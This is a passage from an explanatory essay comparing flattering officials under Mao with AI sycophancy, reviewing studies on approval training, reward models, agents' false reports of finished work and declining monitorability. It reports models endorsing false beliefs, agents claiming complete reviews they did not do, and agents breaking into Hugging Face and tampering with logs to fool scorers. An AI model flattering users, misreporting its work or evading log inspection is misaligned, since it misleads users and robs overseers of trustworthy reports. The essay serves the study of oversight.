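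AI judges were not clearly better. When Wu explicitly pressured 13 of them to change their choices, the typical judge did so 91% of the time. Wu also trained reward models on data in which half the preferences were randomly reversed, so the data held no information about quality. As Wu picked the highest-scoring answer from larger sets, up to 64, its score kept rising but its quality did not really improve. An overseer who looked only at the score would have thought the answers were getting better.

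### When training increases flattery

Shapira and colleagues work out when RLHF makes a chatbot endorse a user's false belief more often. They assume that developers have unlimited data on raters' preferences and that training finds the exact optimum. Their main theorem gives the change in how often the chatbot endorses the belief:

Change in agreement = Cov(*A*, exp(*r*/*β*)) / *Z*

*A* is 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise. *Z* is the average of exp(*r*/*β*) over the answers the chatbot gave before training. (Shapira and colleagues write *β* for what is 1/*β* here.) If answers that endorse the belief tend to have larger weights, the covariance, Cov, is positive and training increases flattery. In the first row of the example after training, the covariance is 0.275 and *Z* is 1.344, so the flattering share rises by 0.205, from 20% to about 40%.

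Gentle training increases flattery when agreeing answers score higher on average. Under strong training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose honest answers all score 0, while nine in ten flattering answers score −1 and the tenth scores 3. Flattery scores worse on average, and at a *β* of 4 its share of answers falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. A lower *β* means stronger training, which favours the highest-scoring flattery, so the share rises to 37% at a *β* of 1 and to 91% at 0.5.

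Shapira and colleagues note that training has little flattery to amplify if the chatbot is already confident of the truth whatever the user believes. In the original example, a chatbot that started out flattering 1% of the time would reach 3% at a *β* of 1. Strong training weakens this protection, and the same chatbot would reach 36% at a *β* of 0.25.

They then show how the scores depend on the raters' preferences. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the average of these logarithms is positive, a reward model that can represent the raters' preferences exactly will score agreement higher on average. A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee this. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement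 54% of the time overall, yet the reward model scores correction higher on average, because the strong preference in the tenth pairing outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

The proposed remedy subtracts points from answers that endorse a false belief, just enough to keep agreement from rising above its original level. In the first example, the penalty is one point, and the flattering share returns to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this remedy changes the trained chatbot less than any other way of preventing an increase. The remedy does not remove flattery that was there at the start.

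During training, developers would also need to detect which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. This is difficult when a user only hints at a belief, and the chatbot may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the remedy, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

They tested whether reward models favour agreement by adding a wrong suggestion from the user, or a challenge to a correct answer, to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the others.

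This supports the theorem, but it also means the reward models favoured correction on most questions. Approval training can therefore push a chatbot towards honesty on one question and flattery on another, and its overall effect depends on how common each kind of question is. In this experiment, a chatbot was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

### Flattery before approval training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers publish the intermediate versions: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Its three tests counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and how often it validated users or avoided correcting them when giving personal advice. The table shows averages across the three models.

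| Test | Text prediction only | After example conversations | After approval training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattery in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Approval training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In SmolLM3, it reduced the share of abandoned answers from 53% to 48%. OLMo 3's biggest rise in agreement with opinions, nearly 12 points, came from a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check rather than answers people liked.

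Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example conversations. The models had also seen 7 to 43 times as many example conversations as approval comparisons.

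This is good evidence that approval training is not the only cause of sycophancy, but it may still contribute. In all three models, preferred answers produced the sycophantic pattern more strongly than rejected ones, so the comparisons did favour flattery. Many of the example conversations were also written by larger AI models that had gone through approval training, so the small models may have copied flattery that human raters had rewarded elsewhere. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the leading commercial models because their intermediate versions and training data are not public.

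### Current models and their users

Flattery remains common in recent models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, on decisions where a person already leaned one way. Every model gave more considerations for that leaning than against it. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. This measure doesn't show that the considerations were false, and a person's first choice may often be the better one.

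Jittham's experiment comes closer to measuring harm, but it used older models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, and the experimenter then contradicted each answer. On average, the models abandoned a correct answer in 19% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6%. Accuracy seems to have fallen, but the size of the drop is less certain, because those figures imply about 13 percentage points, whereas Jittham reports 6.3 compared with a separate single-answer test.

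*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests like these have a more basic weakness. Sycophancy means trying to win someone's approval, but none of the studies the paper reviews measured how people perceived the answers. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be unstable rather than sycophantic. One that adapts its answer to a user's profession may be personalising it, which the user might want. The paper suggests a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", when researchers haven't measured people's perceptions.

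Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did measure them. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, three sets of instructions and compared the resulting versions with the ordinary one. They told the objective version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the mildly flattering version to be supportive and criticize gently, and the strongly flattering version to agree even at the expense of accuracy. They first tested all four versions without human participants.

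| Version | Told both sides of a dispute they were not in the wrong | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19% | 82% |
| Ordinary | 25% | 60% |
| Mildly flattering | 41% | 45% |
| Strongly flattering | 63% | 9% |

The versions performed almost equally well on general-knowledge questions when no user expressed an opinion, so the instructions had not made the model less knowledgeable. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version lower than the strongly flattering one for respect (3.66 against 4.47), and lower than the ordinary version for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

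Training on these ratings would therefore lead a company away from its most accurate version. But the company would have little reason to add flattery, because neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. Another 198 people used the versions to improve emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so their participants never chose a false answer over a true one. The instructions also changed the model's tone and its willingness to disagree. People may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them. If so, a warmer version might have been just as accurate and more popular.

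### Claims of finished work

An AI system can also mislead people about what it has done, even if they have expressed no opinion for it to echo. This matters most for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a file editor. People often read only the agent's final report, but the agent's log records which files it opened.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used these logs to check 12 models on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of the 1,140 trials. The table shows what five of the models, and all 12 together, reported in those incomplete reviews.

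| Model | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents opened more files when asked to delegate part of the work to other agents, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

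These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues chose long, demanding reviews after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Grok-4.6's record is less serious than its total of misleading reports suggests, because failing to mention an unopened file is less serious than claiming to have read it.

Still, coding agents often make false or unsupported claims in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. The study also examined claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case an agent reported that it had repaired a database, but its code discarded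 every instruction that should have created the missing tables. The user found out only when the same errors came back.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies problems that users reported, including 679 cases (10.3%) in which agents misreported their own actions. These complaints can't show how often agents misreport, because users who received accurate reports had no reason to complain.

Training may encourage such reports if the grader, a person or another AI model, sees only the final message. The grader then cannot tell an agent that read every file from one that only claims it did, and it may mark down an agent that admits a gap. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang, He and colleagues cite a similar case, a model trained to predict the output of software tools. It learned to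 add assurances of success, and its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate.

Smyth and colleagues did not test whether this explains their results. Another possible explanation, they suggest, is that the training tasks were so short that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only later, on tasks long enough for the model to stop early.

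### Training for honest reports

OpenAI tried to correct o3 by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it had failed. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work, and the models gave misleading reports in 94% of the reviews they left incomplete. The training evidently did not teach them to admit when they had left a possible task unfinished, though it may still have helped, because nobody knows how they would have behaved without it.

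Anthropic's models have improved on some of the company's own honesty tests, whose results it publishes in the system cards that accompany new models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing one of these cards, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its programming work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models often invented the output of tools they did not have, while Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

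These gains did not extend to every kind of report. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 gave a misleading account in 40 of its 100 trials, despite its low rate of dishonest summaries on Anthropic's test. Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" and more likely to assert something false when instructed to. In the card for Opus 5, published that July, Anthropic described a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Successive models differ in many ways, so readers cannot tell from the cards which change in training made a model more or less honest.

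A grader could instead compare each report with the agent's log. Yang, He and colleagues built an AI tool that does this. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a combined measure of how well it identified faithful and unfaithful reports. The model behind the tool scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. They have not yet used the tool to train an agent.

Agents may also learn to falsify the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool use. A grader therefore needs a log that the agent cannot alter.

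## How far does the comparison between officials and AI systems hold?

The comparison explains fairly well how false reports arise, but it is less useful for working out what a superior can do about them. If developers reward an AI system for answers that look good, it will tend to give pleasing answers, much as officials send pleasing reports when a ruler promotes them for good news. But developers can test and alter an AI system in ways that no ruler could with an official.

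The comparison rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The superior cannot check the facts for himself.
2. He rewards reports by the impression they make on him.
3. He acts on the reports.

If all three are true, reports will drift towards what he already believes or wants to hear, and his decisions will suffer. Prendergast's model of yes men adds the condition that the reporter must have some idea of what the superior thinks. Officials and AI systems both meet this condition easily. For example, Mao praised huge harvests in public, and people often include their opinion when they ask a chatbot a question.

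### Can the superior check the facts?

China's leaders could have sent people to weigh the grain, but they relied on local officials to do it. When collectors found too little grain, Mao accused peasants of hiding it. So in practice he could not check the harvest, and that was partly his own fault.

Whether people can check an AI system's work depends on the task. A program passes its tests or fails them, and proof-checking software accepts a proof or rejects it. Developers can reward such results without asking for anyone's opinion, so flattery gains the system nothing. In mathematics and much of programming, this is a strong objection to the comparison.

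But many requests have no such test, like those for advice about a quarrel or a summary of documents nobody else will read. A test can also reward the wrong thing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has caught models trying to cheat on its tests. And training on checkable answers can make a model more agreeable on other tasks, as happened with OLMo 3.

### Rewards without fear or intent

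Officials under Mao risked their careers and their freedom, and an AI system risks nothing comparable. But the argument doesn't depend on this kind of fear. In Prendergast's model, workers conform simply because their pay depends on a supervisor's opinion.

Reports can also become distorted without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a ruler has 100 officials, of whom 20 are sincere optimists who always overestimate the harvest. Each year he keeps the optimists and replaces a quarter of the others, and one in five of the newcomers is an optimist. After ten years he has 52 optimists, and after twenty he has 71. The reports he receives get steadily less accurate, although no official has lied or changed his habits.

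Approval training is more like this selection than like a threat, because it changes how the system tends to answer. A frightened official may tell his friends the truth, and might tell the ruler too if he felt safe. A chatbot can keep flattering users after training ends, when nobody is scoring its answers. An amnesty might help officials speak honestly, but reassuring a chatbot would not stop the flattery, so developers have to change its training or instructions.

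With AI systems, the person who rewards a report may also differ from the person who acts on it. A ruler usually does both, so officials can learn that a particular ruler prefers bluntness. A chatbot's habits come largely from its developers' data and raters, so a user who dislikes flattery may get it anyway.

Batzner and colleagues object to the word "sycophancy". It comes from ancient Athens, where it came to mean making false accusations for personal advantage, and it implies human agency and motives. The objection is fair, but the argument still holds if we replace "the system wants approval" with "training favoured answers that won approval".

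The difference matters for predicting what a system will do in a new situation. Someone who flatters for gain should stop when it no longer benefits them, while someone who flatters out of habit may continue. Habit alone does not explain the behavior of some recent agents very well. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that expected a scorer to inspect their logs tried out ways to tamper with the logs. That looks more like pursuing a goal, though it doesn't establish that the agents had motives like an official's.

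### Does flattery change the judge?

People act on what chatbots tell them, as Mao acted on false harvest figures when he proposed sowing less land. Flattery could do further damage if it made people worse at judging the next answer.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those whose behaviour it endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

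In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that an identical reply came from AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much. The experiments had no neutral AI system for comparison, so part of the measured effect may come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

People may also distrust the wrong source. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made them less so. Participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

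Even a perfectly logical person can be misled if he doesn't realise that a chatbot is choosing evidence to suit him. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guess the rule behind them. The real rule is that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

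Suppose the real rule is broad and fits 100 sequences, while a user's narrower guess fits ten of those. He thinks the two rules are equally likely, and the chatbot shows him a sequence that fits both. He assumes it picked the sequence at random from all those that fit whichever rule is correct. The chance of seeing that sequence would then be 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad one, so his confidence in the wrong answer rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. If the chatbot had picked at random, the first example would have had a 90% chance of proving him wrong.

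Batista and Griffiths then gave the puzzle to 557 people. Each saw three sequences and discussed them with a version of GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot behaved | Share of people who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose examples that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
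| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately flattering versions did. But people could get evidence only from the chatbot, and nobody attempted the puzzle without one, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better alone.

The best evidence that ordinary flattery does less harm comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision problems, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they leaned, and some then consulted an AI system before deciding. The system was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had AI advice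 than if they had none. On problems with a correct answer, the advice made people more accurate.

Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had instead expected AI advice to drive people further apart. When the experimenters made the system much more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but people still did not end up significantly further apart than those without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and adjust for it, as a ruler might discount his officials' reports, but fail to adjust for an unusual amount. They also write that the experiments on political attitudes found effects only from some models made unusually agreeable or disagreeable, and none from standard models.

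The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare flattery with different alternatives. A flattering AI system can leave people more sure of themselves than a critical one would, but better informed than if they had no adviser. It probably does most harm when it has little new information to offer, or when the user has told it only one side of a quarrel.

Naveed and Fain's experiment also suggests that flattery affects confidence more than opinions. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of policy discussions, with no significant difference between the flattering, ordinary and objective versions. But they became less confident in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the ordinary one. The evidence for this difference weakened when Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

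### Could flattery escalate?

During the Great Leap Forward, newspapers publicized each claim of a record harvest, and the next commune had to claim more. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a possible equivalent for AI. Biased answers influence people's decisions, and those decisions produce text and ratings that developers use to train the next model, which becomes even more biased.

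Flattery would escalate in this way only if people demanded more of it as they grew used to it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes over time by assigning 1,364 people either to discuss personal matters with an AI system for three weeks or to a group without one. People with the sycophantic system felt increasingly understood by it, but they did not become more certain of their views. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who had used a neutral system (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others.

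This is some evidence that flattery raises the standard by which people judge their human advisers. A ruler used to courtiers might similarly find an honest minister tiresome. The finding isn't evidence that people need ever more flattery from the AI system itself. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found that people with a sycophantic system increasingly used it over three weeks to answer subjective personal questions, but this trend did not differ significantly from those for balanced or challenging systems.

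Other results suggest that people want only so much flattery. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three systems, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or challenging one. But Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate extra flattery more highly than the ordinary chatbot's level of flattery, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic system less useful and less enjoyable. Companies therefore have a reason to keep some flattery but little reason to keep adding more. Officials competing over harvest claims have no such limit, because the largest claim wins even when it is absurd.

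AI agents' reports of finished work may be closer to the Chinese case. Once most agents claim to have read every file, an agent that admits to missing some looks worse to a grader who sees only the reports, just as an honest harvest figure looked worse beside inflated ones. The experiments on flattery do not test this. The exaggeration also has a limit, because the most an agent can claim is that it read every file.

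### What an overseer can do that a ruler could not

An overseer can ask the same AI system the same question repeatedly, changing only the opinion included with the question. The official in the earlier example found a harvest of 100, believed the ruler expected 200, and reported 160. The ruler could not work out the true figure without knowing how much weight the official gave to pleasing him.

Suppose an AI system responds in the same way. It answers 160 to a user who expects 200, and 70 in a fresh conversation with a user who expects 50. The expectation changed by 150 and the answer by 90, so the weight on pleasing the user is 90/150, or 0.6. The overseer can use this weight to calculate the true harvest, which is 100.

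Real systems do not follow so simple a formula, but the two answers would still show that the user's opinion had affected the result. Overseers can also ask questions whose answers they already know. Jittham did both with the hotel reviews, and found that asking "Are you sure?" made the models reverse 4 to 11% of their answers. An overseer who keeps questioning a system in one conversation may therefore add to the pressure he is trying to measure, so it is better to start a new conversation each time.

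Developers can also change what they reward, but first they have to notice that something is wrong. Wu randomly reversed 10% of the human preferences used to train a reward model. The model's rate of agreement with people's choices, which is the usual check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points. More sensitive tests detected the damage, but they required several trained models or data already known to be sound, and developers often have neither.

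### Many copies, few dissenters

Peng Dehuai contradicted Mao, and Dmitry Kozak warned Putin against invading Ukraine. An overseer who consults a second copy of a model is less likely to hear such a warning, because both copies had the same training. Suppose five advisers are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

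Different models are not fully independent either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined the answers of 15 models by majority vote. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell when a dissenting model was right.

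Using AI judges from several companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may also bias many human raters in the same direction, in which case checking whether they agree will not expose the bias. An overseer can look for contradictions instead, since a system that asserts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. But as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, this will not reveal a consistent error that the models share.

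Uniformity also makes bias easier to correct for. Chinese provinces exaggerated the 1958 harvest by such different amounts that no single discount could have corrected their reports. If an overseer measures the bias of one copy of a model, the result applies to every other copy used in the same way. The overseer still has to measure it separately for different subjects, because a model can flatter people about their essays yet correct their mistakes in chemistry.

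### Will the overseer's advantage last?

Overseers can also examine an AI system's actions, its internal activity and the reasoning it writes out before answering. A ruler could have his officials' letters opened, but he had nothing quite like this access. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

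This advantage may be shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports AISI's results from testing leading models before release. Many of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI similarly expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. It measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write out. Better pretraining improves the first ability, and later training can improve the second. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of monitorability.

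Comparing answers to the same question does not require reading a system's reasoning, so the method could still work if written reasoning becomes less informative. It would fail if a system could recognise the comparison as a test and answer honestly only then, like an official who keeps one accurate set of books for the inspector.
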